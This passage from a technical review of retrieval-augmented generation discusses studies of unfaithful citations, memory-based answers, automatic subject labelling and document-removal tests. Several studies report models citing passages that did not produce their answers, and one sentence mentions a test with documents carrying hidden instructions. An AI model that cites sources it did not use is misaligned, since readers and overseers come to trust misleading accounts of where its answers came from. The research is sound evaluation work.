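The model cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon speech. The speech has nothing to do with *Rocky*, so the model probably chose it because the name matched.

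Wallat and colleagues first published their results in December 2024. They tried three kinds of passage and scored only the answers that repeated the original words, about two-thirds of the total.

| Passage that received the words | Answers scored | Doctored passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| A random one | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| One the model had cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

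The highest of these figures, 57%, is the share of doctored passages that were cited in one condition. The paper's abstract claims that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the test doesn't measure that, and an ordinary collection has no doctored passages.

The test also can't show that the answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited passages 1 and 2 and may well have used them. The test shows that the model sometimes cites a passage merely because it contains the right words. Anyone who opened the Nixon speech would notice the mistake. The worry is that the same habit may also produce citations to passages that do support the claim, where nobody would notice it.

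Wallat and colleagues checked whether the doctored passages might have supplied the answers. In the second condition, they took the 273 cases in which the model had cited the doctored passage and gave the model only that passage. It reproduced the statement in 57 cases, compared with 111 when it had only the passages it originally cited. Most of the doctored passages were therefore not enough to produce the answer, but the original passages also often failed to do so, which makes the comparison less conclusive.

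### A control for the planting test

A change to a prompt can affect the output for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. The model might, for example, have cited the passage anyway. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control that lacked the planted words, and subtracted one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | no words planted)

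They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and set it to give the same answer whenever it received the same prompt. Every sentence of its answer had to end with exactly one citation. In their main condition, they copied four words from one of these sentences into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. The control rate in this condition is zero by definition, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer.

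The test with random passages required a control rate, because the model might cite the new passage even without the planted words. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control matters most for passages that the original answer had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the answer cited them, so the control rate is 100% when a citation anywhere in the answer counts, and planting the words could only lower it. The model cited the doctored passages 79% to 90% of the time, 10 to 21 percentage points below the control. This high raw rate is a result of how they chose the passages, not evidence of frequent post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

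This artefact may not affect the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage, because by their description they counted only citations attached to the original words.

The next table gives the corrected rates for the other two conditions. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Dataset | Uncited retrieved passage | Random passage |
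|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

When Khan and Bhuyan planted a sentence's words in another retrieved passage, the citation moved to that passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions, but their figures don't establish how many of the original citations were unfaithful.

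Even a change in citation may not indicate a fault. In one example, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan add the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites the summary instead, although the article about Ledger is still in the prompt.

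Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are now in the passage. The cartoon summary also mentions the Joker just before the planted words, so the two together nearly state the claim. This explanation is much weaker for the Nixon speech. It may also be part of the reason related passages received more citations than random ones in both studies. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

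### Why the two studies' rates differ

On Natural Questions, inserting words into an uncited passage led the model to cite it 57% of the time in one study and 14% in the other. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies differ in almost every detail.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters, trained for RAG | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 7 billion parameters, general-purpose |
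| Planted words | The words the model had marked as cited, often a name | The four consecutive words of the sentence with the most letters |
| Citations allowed | Several per statement; three on average | Exactly one per sentence |
| Answers scored | Only those that repeated the original words | All answers in the required format |

The number of citations allowed may matter a great deal. Command R+ could add the Nixon speech to two good citations without dropping either, while Qwen had to drop the article about Ledger to cite the cartoon. Command R+ also wrote each answer first without citations and then again with them, which may make it more likely to fit sources to a finished answer.

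The difference in scoring explains only part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan object to discarding answers that don't repeat the original words. In their control runs, where nothing was planted, the same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so their appearance isn't evidence that the planting had an effect. But even if none of the discarded answers had cited the doctored passage, the 57% would fall only to 39% (273 of 702).

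### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model that gets better at finding answers also gets better at citing sources for them. They used Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many answers and receives a reward for the correct ones.

The agents did not clearly improve on the original model. On Natural Questions, their citations followed the planted words 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the original. Only one of the twelve differences across the four datasets was statistically significant. On RAGTruth, R-Search's rate was 5.9%, which was worse than the original model's 2.9%.

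The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had searched for themselves in training. Still, the result is not surprising, because the rewards did not depend on which passage the agents cited.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in the agents Search-R1 and ReSearch. They had a language model judge whether the agents' written reasoning made proper use of what a search had just returned. On HotpotQA, the versions they tested scored at most 0.59 out of 1. An agent they trained with additional rewards for faithful reasoning scored about 14% higher than the comparable version of Search-R1 and also answered more questions correctly.

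Rewards designed to improve more than the final answer can therefore do so. But the judge compared the reasoning with the search results, so a high score shows that the two agree, not that the results caused the reasoning. Khan and Bhuyan propose training models with the planting test and penalizing them whenever a citation follows the planted words.

### Answers that come from memory

The planting test examines the citation, whereas *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines the answer, and so tests the first of the two consequences that Wallat and colleagues derived. Abbas and colleagues replace a value, usually a year, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, that value came from the passages. If it repeats the original value, they classify the claim as coming from memory.

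For example, when the passages about the first iPhone were changed to give the year 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When a date in the passages about the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the same model still answered correctly that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of the altered passages for that answer.

On the main dataset, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 8.2% for the 7-billion version and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These figures exclude answers that contained neither value. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it has a citation.

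The same figures are also evidence against a stronger version of the third view, that the passages have little effect on the answer. The models followed the passages in the large majority of cases, even when they could give another answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original year 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved it by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably closer to what happens with believable documents.

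Like Khan and Bhuyan, they found an artefact. The first version of their test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Even the corrected test works by creating a conflict between the passages and the model's memory, but in ordinary use the two usually agree. If a passage gives the year 1037 and the model would have written 1037 without it, either the passage or the model's memory may be enough to produce the answer, and the answer may have no single source.

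Wallat and colleagues propose that when a model did not use the documents, it should be able to cite its own memory or leave out the citation. One model studied by Abbas and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, did something similar without being asked. In about a quarter of its answers, it gave both the altered value and the original, and objected that the passages seemed wrong. Readers of these answers can see that there are two sources of information, but only when the sources disagree.

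### Inside one model's citations

None of these tests involves examining the model's internals. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined those of Llama-3.1-8B using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another and measures what changes.

The model answered each question twice, with a different prompt each time. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the first prompt contained a document that answers it: "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The second contained an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. The instructions were to cite the document only if the model used it. After "Kampala", the model could therefore write either an opening bracket, to begin a citation, or a full stop. The bracket was more likely than the full stop when the document was relevant, and less likely when it was unrelated.

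Van Dort and Heuss then copied the internal values at one point in the network from one run into the other, and calculated how much of the difference this restored:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the strength of the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one, and 1 after values from the first run are copied into the second. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the copied values restored half the difference.

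One of the most influential points was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but the model reads the document first, so its internal values at that word depend on the document. Copying these values was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's early layers mark "Uganda" as a name that also occurs in the document, and that later layers use this mark to choose between a bracket and a full stop.

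The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. This suggests that the citation depends more on the match between names than on the production of the answer.

In another experiment, Van Dort and Heuss multiplied the output of the parts of the network that favour citing by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, so the model's citations can change while its answers stay the same. However, when they applied the same method to HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, so these parts apparently do more than place citations.

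Van Dort and Heuss describe citing as a process that runs in parallel with answering. Their evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because they did not trace how the model produces the answer and so could not measure how much the two processes overlap. They also found that signals from earlier in the network come together at the answer word.

The choice of documents is also a problem, because the document that mentions Uganda is the one that answers the question, so the two runs differ in both respects. A document that mentions only Uganda's coffee exports would help separate the two. If the model still cited it after answering "Kampala", the shared name alone would be enough to prompt the citation. The detailed analysis also covers only one eight-billion-parameter model, one sentence template and one document at a time.

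If other models cite in this way, labelled indexes may have a problem that none of these studies tested. Label matching selects passages because they share names with the question, and this citation mechanism also responds to shared names. In the Melbourne Beach example, document 246 matched "Tropical Storm Fay" but contained nothing about rain. A generator that responds to shared names might cite it anyway, and the match record would then seem to confirm the citation even though both reflected only the shared name.

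The effect may be small. BM25 and dense retrieval also tend to return passages that share names with the question. And if every passage in the prompt mentions Fay, the name does not make the generator more likely to cite one passage than another. A direct test would run the same generator on passages from a labelled index and on passages from a dense retriever, and compare how often it cites passages containing planted words.

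### Checking the passage anyway

A defender of labelled indexes can reply that a reader usually wants to know whether an answer is right, and can check this without knowing how the model produced it. If the model answers that Melbourne Beach received 25.28 inches of rain, the reader can open document 565 and find the figure. The document is good evidence even if the model wrote the number from memory, just as a footnote is still useful when the writer looked up the source for something they already knew.

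Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, draw the distinction behind this reply. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports a statement, and a contributive attribution names a source that influenced the model in producing it. Checking the first kind requires only the statement and the source. Checking the second also requires the model, because the answer depends on what the model would have produced without that source. (Worledge and colleagues mainly have training data in mind, but the distinction applies equally to retrieved passages.)

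A labelled index is useful for the first kind of check regardless of how the generator produced the answer, because readers can use the labels to find the most promising document. That may be enough for someone who looks up a single fact and reads the source.

Those who give this reply accept the third view's main point, that the match record and the cited passage may justify the answer but don't explain why the model gave it. One practical drawback, Worledge and colleagues point out, is that if an answer is wrong, checking it against sources does little to show how to correct the model.

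Whether a chatbot uses the document it cites also matters when the document changes. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days, and its chatbot gives this answer and cites the policy. The citation is correct whether the number came from the policy or from the chatbot's training. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, a chatbot that uses the document will give the new number, but one that relies on its training may still answer 30 days and cite the policy. A customer who opens the policy will see the error, but the shop could not have predicted it from the earlier correct citations.

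Automatic citation checkers may not catch such errors either. Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model that judges if a passage supports a statement would score claims from memory lower than claims from the passages. When it compared Qwen2.5-7B's answers with the passages they cited, it gave the claim from memory the lower score in 53% of pairs containing one claim of each kind, where guessing would give 50%.

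Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how models choose citations, since a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the altered passages contradicted those answers. A person who compared 1037 with 1866 would probably have noticed the mismatch, so the result mainly exposes a weakness in the software. Their argument does hold for unaltered passages. The passage would then give 1037, and even a perfect check would approve the citation without showing where the model got the year.

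The reply therefore depends on someone reading the passages. Whether people do so, or just trust an answer more because it has citations, is a separate question. Even reading the cited passages may not be enough. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which an answer cited exactly the right two documents, but removing any one of seven uncited documents also changed the answer or its citations.

The match record lists everything the system retrieved, so it can help a reader find documents the answer doesn't cite. In the hurricane forecast example, a reader who checked only document 19 would find the model's figures there, but the list also includes document 230, which gives a different forecast.

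## Whether the labels themselves can be trusted

The case for labelled indexes depends on the labels being right and none being missing. A language model now often assigns them, and why it chose one label over another is about as hard to explain as an embedding. So some of the opacity of dense retrieval moves from searching to indexing. It may do less harm there, because anyone can check a label against its document before a question arrives, and one correction improves every later search, though a mistake also affects every search until someone corrects it.

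### Labels from the text and labels from a list

Librarians call indexing "derived" when the labels come from the document's own words, and "assigned" when the labeller chooses them from a fixed vocabulary. Arana-Catania, Pink and Roe (2026), in *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora*, trace the distinction to the indexing scholar Lancaster. The place and storm names in Hypercube-RAG are mostly derived labels, while HyPE's Wikipedia categories are assigned.

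A derived label is easy to check because the reader can search the document for the word, but it depends on the author's wording. MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, uses assigned labels called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* gives the example of a paper that only mentions "heart attacks" but can be found under the heading "myocardial infarction". *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (2025) gives the opposite example of a study that excluded patients with diabetes. Its abstract may contain the word "diabetes", so software that simply copied terms from the text would give it that label, but it should not have a diabetes heading.

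Assigned labels avoid both problems, but only if the labeller correctly judges what a document is about. Language models also sometimes invent headings. Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, cite an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote Library of Congress headings for 30 theses. Only about half were both valid and specific enough. Tang and Jiang propose looking up each heading in the library's online list, which would catch an invented heading but not a real one assigned to the wrong document.

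### A test on a library catalogue

*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition to label records from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Fourteen teams submitted results. Their software used each record's title and abstract to suggest subjects from a list of 204,739. The organisers compared the suggestions with the subjects in the catalogue, chosen by librarians who also had access to the full text. TIB's subject specialists then judged the suggestions for 122 records.

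The table gives the results for the first five suggestions from each of the four leading entries. Precision is the percentage of suggestions that were correct, and recall is the percentage of correct subjects that the software suggested.

| Entry | Precision, catalogue | Recall, catalogue | Precision, specialists | Recall, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif (National Library of Finland) | 26 | 49 | 46 | 30 |
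| DUTIR831 | 26 | 48 | 49 | 32 |
| RUC Team | 23 | 44 | 48 | 29 |
| German National Library | 25 | 47 | 53 | 34 |

Only about one suggestion in four matched the catalogue. This is a harsh measure, because if a record has only three subjects, at most three of five suggestions (60%) can match. The specialists accepted about half of the suggestions. For the German National Library's entry, the figure rises to 74% if it includes subjects that the specialists considered technically correct but irrelevant.

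Recall was lower in the specialists' review. When they approved a subject that the catalogue lacked, they added it to the list of subjects the record should have had, so five suggestions covered a smaller share of that list. The columns are only roughly comparable because the two sets of records differ, but the catalogue was evidently missing suitable labels too.

Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, explain how the German National Library's entry works. Several language models suggest keywords freely. An embedding model replaces each keyword with the closest subject on the official list, and another language model rates how well that subject fits the record. The final score is

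s = 0.3 × support + 0.7 × rating

A subject has more support when more of the 20 combinations of model and prompt led to it, and when their keywords were closer to it.

An embedding helps to decide which readable label a document gets. It can lead to a badly wrong label when the list has no suitable subject. The competition's list left out country names, for example, and the software matched them to unrelated subjects. Requiring a minimum similarity did not solve the problem, so Kluge and Kähler added 109,382 names to the list, which let a country match its own name, and then removed those names from the final results.

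Kluge and Kähler also checked 50 records by hand. The system found 86 of the librarians' 140 subjects (61%). It suggested something close for another 20 and only distant subjects for the remaining 34. It did best with specific terms that appeared in the title or abstract and often missed general ones. It suggested "international law" and "European law" where the librarians had chosen "law", and "agriculture" where they had chosen "agricultural policy". A person would see the connection, but a search for the exact label "law" would miss the record. Kluge and Kähler considered 44 of the 140 subjects hard to infer from the title and abstract, so the full text might have helped.

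In *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026) had librarians check the output of three systems for 50 records from the same library. One system copies subjects from similar records. For a book called *Sprachwissenschaft im Fokus* ("Linguistics in Focus"), it copied the correct subject, German, from a similar record, but also copied English, Spanish and Romance languages. Another system generates keywords and matches them to the official list, as the German National Library's entry does. Most of its errors occurred during matching, when a concept was ambiguous or missing from the list.

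Some alternative names in the list refer to more than one subject. "Wastewater analysis, indicator", for example, refers to seven, each a different measurement. Such shared names are rare, but the mistakes they cause are hard to notice because the wrong subject is also an official heading.

A passing word can also mislead a model. Arana-Catania and colleagues trained language models to reproduce the printed indexes of two works by Voltaire. Their best model labelled a page about Alexander the Great "galanterie", apparently because Voltaire mentions a periodical called the *Mercure galant*. In another article, Voltaire mocks priests for celebrating war, without using the word "priest". For one page of that article, the model chose "demonism" and "food" and left out "war", "Catholic Church" and "religion", although all three labels were available.

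### When people disagree about the label

These tests mostly count a label as wrong if a librarian or indexer did not choose it. On a page about bees, Voltaire's indexer chose "bees" and "anthropomorphism", and the model added "experimental science". The addition lowered the model's score, although Arana-Catania and colleagues consider it entirely appropriate because the page discusses a naturalist's observations over twenty years.

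Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, measured how much people disagree. They had used language models to label a huge collection of web pages and wanted to know whether other models could serve as the standard for checking those labels. Six people labelled 1,150 pages, with three people assigned to each half. They recorded the subject, the type of page, the depth of reasoning and the level of education required. Hojel and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

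κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of pages and chance alone would give 60%, κ is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

Agreement (κ) ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and one of two language models. It was 0.81 between the two models. Each of the six people agreed more with the models, on average, than with the other people.

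A mismatch with one person's label is therefore weak evidence that a model is wrong. The models' high agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, because a labeller that always picks the most conventional answer will agree fairly well with everyone, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The figures are averages that include matters of judgement, such as depth of reasoning, and people would probably agree more often on whether an article is about Melbourne Beach.

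Written definitions make it easier to tell who is right. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on descriptions of bioassays, which are laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system. The models classified each assay as cell-based, biochemical, organism-based or another type. Their majority vote matched the label from ChEMBL, an expert-curated database, for 96% of 1,097 assays.

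Of the 43 assays on which the majority disagreed with ChEMBL, 29 also had a label from BARD, a smaller database whose labels had gone through an additional expert check. The models agreed with BARD against ChEMBL on 17 of those 29. The databases also disagreed with each other on 24 (about 10%) of the 236 assays for which van Weesep and colleagues had both labels.

A senior curator then reviewed 17 disputed assays. The curator agreed with the models immediately on six, and on another six after seeing the evidence they gave. In four cases the curator found the models' label plausible but did not settle on a label, and in the last case preferred ChEMBL's. One of the assays used the yeast *Candida albicans* and had "Cell-Based" in its title, so the curator first labelled it cell-based. The curator had overlooked that the official definition counts single-celled organisms as organisms, and noticed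 this only after reading the models' reasons.

This is encouraging, but it is one curator's judgement on a few disputed cases. van Weesep and colleagues did not test whether the curator would have rejected a wrong label backed by persuasive reasons. In the case where the curator rejected the models' label, several models had correctly cited the fact that the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* is a single-celled organism, but still chose "cell-based". A model's stated reason may therefore not be what determined its label, though it can still help a curator who checks it against the description and the definition.

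### Automatic headings in MEDLINE

MEDLINE, which had more than 32 million records in 2024, is a large working example of automatic labelling. The National Library of Medicine moved to fully automated indexing by mid-2022, with people checking only selected records, according to *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*. The main benefit is speed. New articles now get their headings in one day instead of one to three months (National Library of Medicine, 2024).

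The first fully automatic version, MTIA, used a dictionary of headings, synonyms and trigger phrases, and rules that people wrote and refined. In principle, someone could trace a heading back to a phrase and a rule, which is impossible with a neural network. But the headings were still unreliable. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* examined records from February and March 2023 and found that MTIA frequently applied irrelevant or imprecise headings and left out relevant ones.

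A missing heading can keep a study out of a medical review. Reviewers often use a standard filter that excludes records with an animal heading unless they also have the heading "Humans". If a study tests a drug on mice and then on patients, but the software assigns "Mice" and not "Humans", the filter removes the study. *Still a filtering failure?* cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that this filter would wrongly exclude human studies indexed by MTIA at nearly seven times the rate of those indexed by people. The ratio alone does not show how many studies would be lost.

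In April 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network, so neither finding is about the current system. MTIX is much better, but people still need to curate about a third of records, according to *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, a review of 64 publications. They correct mistakes, add missed concepts and repair errors caused by figurative language. The share of records with a wrong or missing heading may be different.

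### How missing labels add up

A labeller that seems accurate can still lose many documents when a question needs several labels at once. Suppose a question about rainfall needs a place, a storm and a theme, and a relevant document has each of the three labels with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it has all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

More than a quarter of the relevant documents would fail to match, although the labeller supplied each label nine times out of ten.

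The next table shows how this changes with the probability p of each label. The second column is p³. The third is 3p² − 2p³ because it also accepts documents with only two of the labels.

| Probability of each label | All three labels | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

The last row uses the rate from the 50 records that Kluge and Kähler checked by hand. That rate is too pessimistic for names that appear in the text, which are much easier to label than abstract subjects. But rare terms may be harder to label than common ones, and a specific question often depends on a rare term.

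Missing labels may not be independent either, since a vague abstract could cause the labeller to miss all three. With p at 0.9, the share of documents with every label lies between 70%, if no document lacks more than one label, and 90%, if the gaps always fall on the same documents.

Accepting two labels out of three would recover most of the lost documents but also return more irrelevant ones. As published, Hypercube-RAG accepts partial matches only if no document covers the whole question. Suppose the collection has ten relevant documents and p, the chance that a relevant document has a given label, is 0.9. The chance that none of the ten has all three labels is 0.271¹⁰, or about two in a million. The system would therefore almost never accept partial matches, and would find an average of 7.3 of the ten.

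Seven of the ten documents are enough for someone who wants a rainfall figure that all ten report. They may not be enough for a medical review, or for a question on which the documents disagree, as the three hurricane outlooks did. A missing document could be the only one with a different answer.

### What the match record can and cannot reveal

A wrong label produces a false match, and the match record includes that label. Anyone who opens the matched document, such as the review of Bergman's film in the music archive, can see the mistake and knows which label to correct.

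If a document is missing from the results because it lacks a label, the match record doesn't show the omission. Suppose the labeller had left "Melbourne Beach" off document 565, the article with the rainfall figure, and the system had returned only documents that matched the place. The user would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the collection had no rainfall figure for the town, even if every label in the record were correct.

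If the labeller writes "Palm Beach" on a document about Palm Bay, the document will appear in searches for Palm Beach and be missing from searches for Palm Bay. Someone who searches for Palm Beach may notice the mistake, but someone who searches for Palm Bay won't.

Even when a document does appear, a missing label can mean either that the document doesn't cover the subject or that the labeller missed a sentence. Document 246, for example, rightly has no rain label in the Melbourne Beach table. A reader who always assumes the subject is absent will sometimes rule out a document that has the answer.

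### Whether dense retrieval's omissions are easier to find

Dense retrieval scores every passage, so a missing label never completely excludes one, although the system does cut off the list at some point. In the search about retinoids, the passage with the answer ranked 23rd, and a patient reader could have found it by continuing past the first ten results. But the list does not show how far to read, and SimLM left the passage about viruses and living cells out of its top 1,000, which is more than anyone would read.

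Nobody seems to have measured which kind of omission people find more easily. Once someone knows about a missed document, the labelled index has a clear advantage, because they can look up the document's labels, see that "Melbourne Beach" is missing and add it. In a dense system they find only a low score. Descriptions of features may suggest a cause, but Park and colleagues' explanation for the passage about viruses did not fit their own numbers. Correcting the retriever may also require new training, which can change other search results.

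Omissions that nobody suspects are harder to find. One way to find them is to write test questions, identify the relevant documents in advance and count how many the system retrieves. By this measure, Hypercube-RAG and the dense retriever e5 missed about the same number of documents in Shi and colleagues' science news collection, though perhaps different ones.

If the labelled index and dense retrieval miss different documents, each can help check the other. A passage that ranks high in dense retrieval but has only two of the three required labels is worth checking for a missed label. For derived labels, an ordinary word search may be enough, since it can list every document that contains "Melbourne Beach" but lacks the label.

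Someone can also check a labelled index without using any questions, by reading 200 documents drawn at random and comparing their contents with their labels. If 20 lack a particular kind of label that they should have, the rate for the whole collection is probably between about 6% and 14%. Two readers may disagree about some cases, especially for broad themes. An embedding has no list of topics to compare with the document, so a reader would first have to think of a question that the document should answer and see where the document ranks.

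## Whether labelled evidence makes an answer's dependence easier to test

A match record ends before the generator starts writing, so it can't show what the answer depended on. Defenders of labelled and graph-based indexes can still argue that these indexes make dependence easier to test, because they divide the evidence into named units. A tester can remove one, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

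The planting test tracks where a citation goes, whereas a removal test tracks the answer itself. The generator answers once with all the evidence and once without one unit, with everything else unchanged. The effect of unit i is

effect(i) = distance between M(S) and M(S \ {i})

where S is the full set of evidence, M(S) is the model's answer from it, and S \ {i} is the set without unit i. For a multiple-choice question, the distance is 1 if the chosen option changes and 0 if it doesn't. For a free-text answer, testers often compare the embeddings of the two answers.

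This procedure doesn't require readable labels. A dense retriever also returns separate passages, and software can delete any one of them without a description of its contents. Labels do make it easier to remove related evidence together, such as every document labelled "Tropical Storm Fay". Graphs also let a tester remove units smaller than a passage.

### Why removing one document at a time is not enough

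Suppose the model receives five documents, and two of them, A and B, report that 25.28 inches of rain fell on Melbourne Beach. If the tester removes only A, the model can still find the figure in B, and if the tester removes only B, the model can still find it in A. Removing any one of the other three doesn't change the answer either. After six runs, one with all the documents and five with a different document missing each time, the answer seems to depend on none of them. The dependence appears only when the tester removes A and B together.

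To be sure of finding every such case, the tester has to try all the combinations. Each document is either in the prompt or not, so five documents give 2⁵ = 32 combinations:

| Documents kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Each additional document doubles the number of combinations. Ten documents give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, and each combination needs at least one run of the model.

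### Searching for the documents that matter

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, RAGE, that searches these combinations for the smallest change that produces a different answer. The tool used Llama 2 7B as the generator and BM25 as the retriever. One search starts with all the documents and removes single documents, then pairs, and so on. Another starts with an empty prompt and adds documents until the model gives the answer under investigation. Among combinations of equal size, RAGE first tries those with the highest retrieval scores or those that receive the most attention inside the model. It stops when the answer first changes or when it reaches a set limit.

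In one example, the model picks Roger Federer as the best tennis player among Federer, Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal. Every combination of documents that produced this answer included the first document, which ranks players by matches won. But when RAGE moved that document to second place, the model picked Djokovic. The answer therefore depended on the order of the documents as well as their contents. This is a problem for removal tests generally, because removing the first document also moves the others up.

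The RAGE paper contains examples but no measurements. The same researchers measured the cost of a fuller search a year later. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, summarise the results of many removals as if-then rules. A retention rule for a set of documents R means that the answer meets some condition whenever all of R is in the prompt, whatever else is there:

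M(T) meets the condition for every T with R ⊆ T ⊆ S

An omission rule means that whenever all of R is missing, the answer meets a condition the user has chosen, such as "the answer is correct" or "the answer contradicts the clinical evidence".

Rorseth and colleagues illustrate this with a medical chatbot that uses five documents to answer whether pulmonary rehabilitation helps people with Long COVID. The search finds that the answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present. Neither document causes the contradiction alone, so checking the documents one at a time could miss the problem.

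The search starts with all five documents and works down to smaller sets. If a set fails the condition, the software can skip all its subsets, because a retention rule has to hold for every larger set too. In this example, the software needs to run only ten of the 32 combinations. Eight contain both document 2 and document 4. The other two are the four-document sets that lack one of them, and their failure rules out the remaining 22.

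Rorseth and colleagues measured how many runs the search avoids, using GPT-5 Mini on 50 HotpotQA questions. With ten documents, the search needed about 500 runs to find all the retention rules and about 250 to find all the omission rules, compared with 1,024 to try every combination of documents. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of documents, and they regard ten documents as the practical limit for a full search.

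One suggestion for larger collections is to test documents in groups, discard the groups that no rule mentions, and split the rest. In a scenario with 50 documents containing hidden instructions, this method finds the one harmful pair in at most 78 runs. A labelled index could supply more meaningful groups than the arbitrary ones used there, but this would save runs only if documents that jointly affect the answer tend to share a label.

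### Correct answers without the necessary documents

HotpotQA lists two necessary documents for each question, so Rorseth and colleagues could compare the rules they found with those they expected. They gave GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both necessary documents and three distractors. The search found nearly all the expected retention rules. But because the models often answered correctly without one or both necessary documents, it also found many unexpected retention rules and missed many expected omission rules. Taking the majority of up to ten answers made little difference, so random variation was not the main cause of these mismatches.

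Sometimes a distractor supplied the missing fact. One question is whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The Shins formed in 1996, and some distractors mention Beastie Boys songs released before then. A model can therefore work out the answer without the document that gives the Beastie Boys' founding year. Here the removal test correctly reveals a dependence that the dataset's makers overlooked.

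In other cases the models guessed, although their instructions were to return "N/A" if the documents did not contain the answer. A model that can answer from memory may be correct whichever documents it receives. "Whenever document 5 is present, the answer is correct" is then a valid rule, even if document 5 is irrelevant. Running the model with no documents would reveal this, but in these experiments the software recorded "N/A" for an empty prompt without running the model.

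Another precaution is to use texts that the model cannot have memorised. *Youtu-GraphRAG* (2025) uses an anonymised dataset for this purpose.

### Removing parts of a graph path

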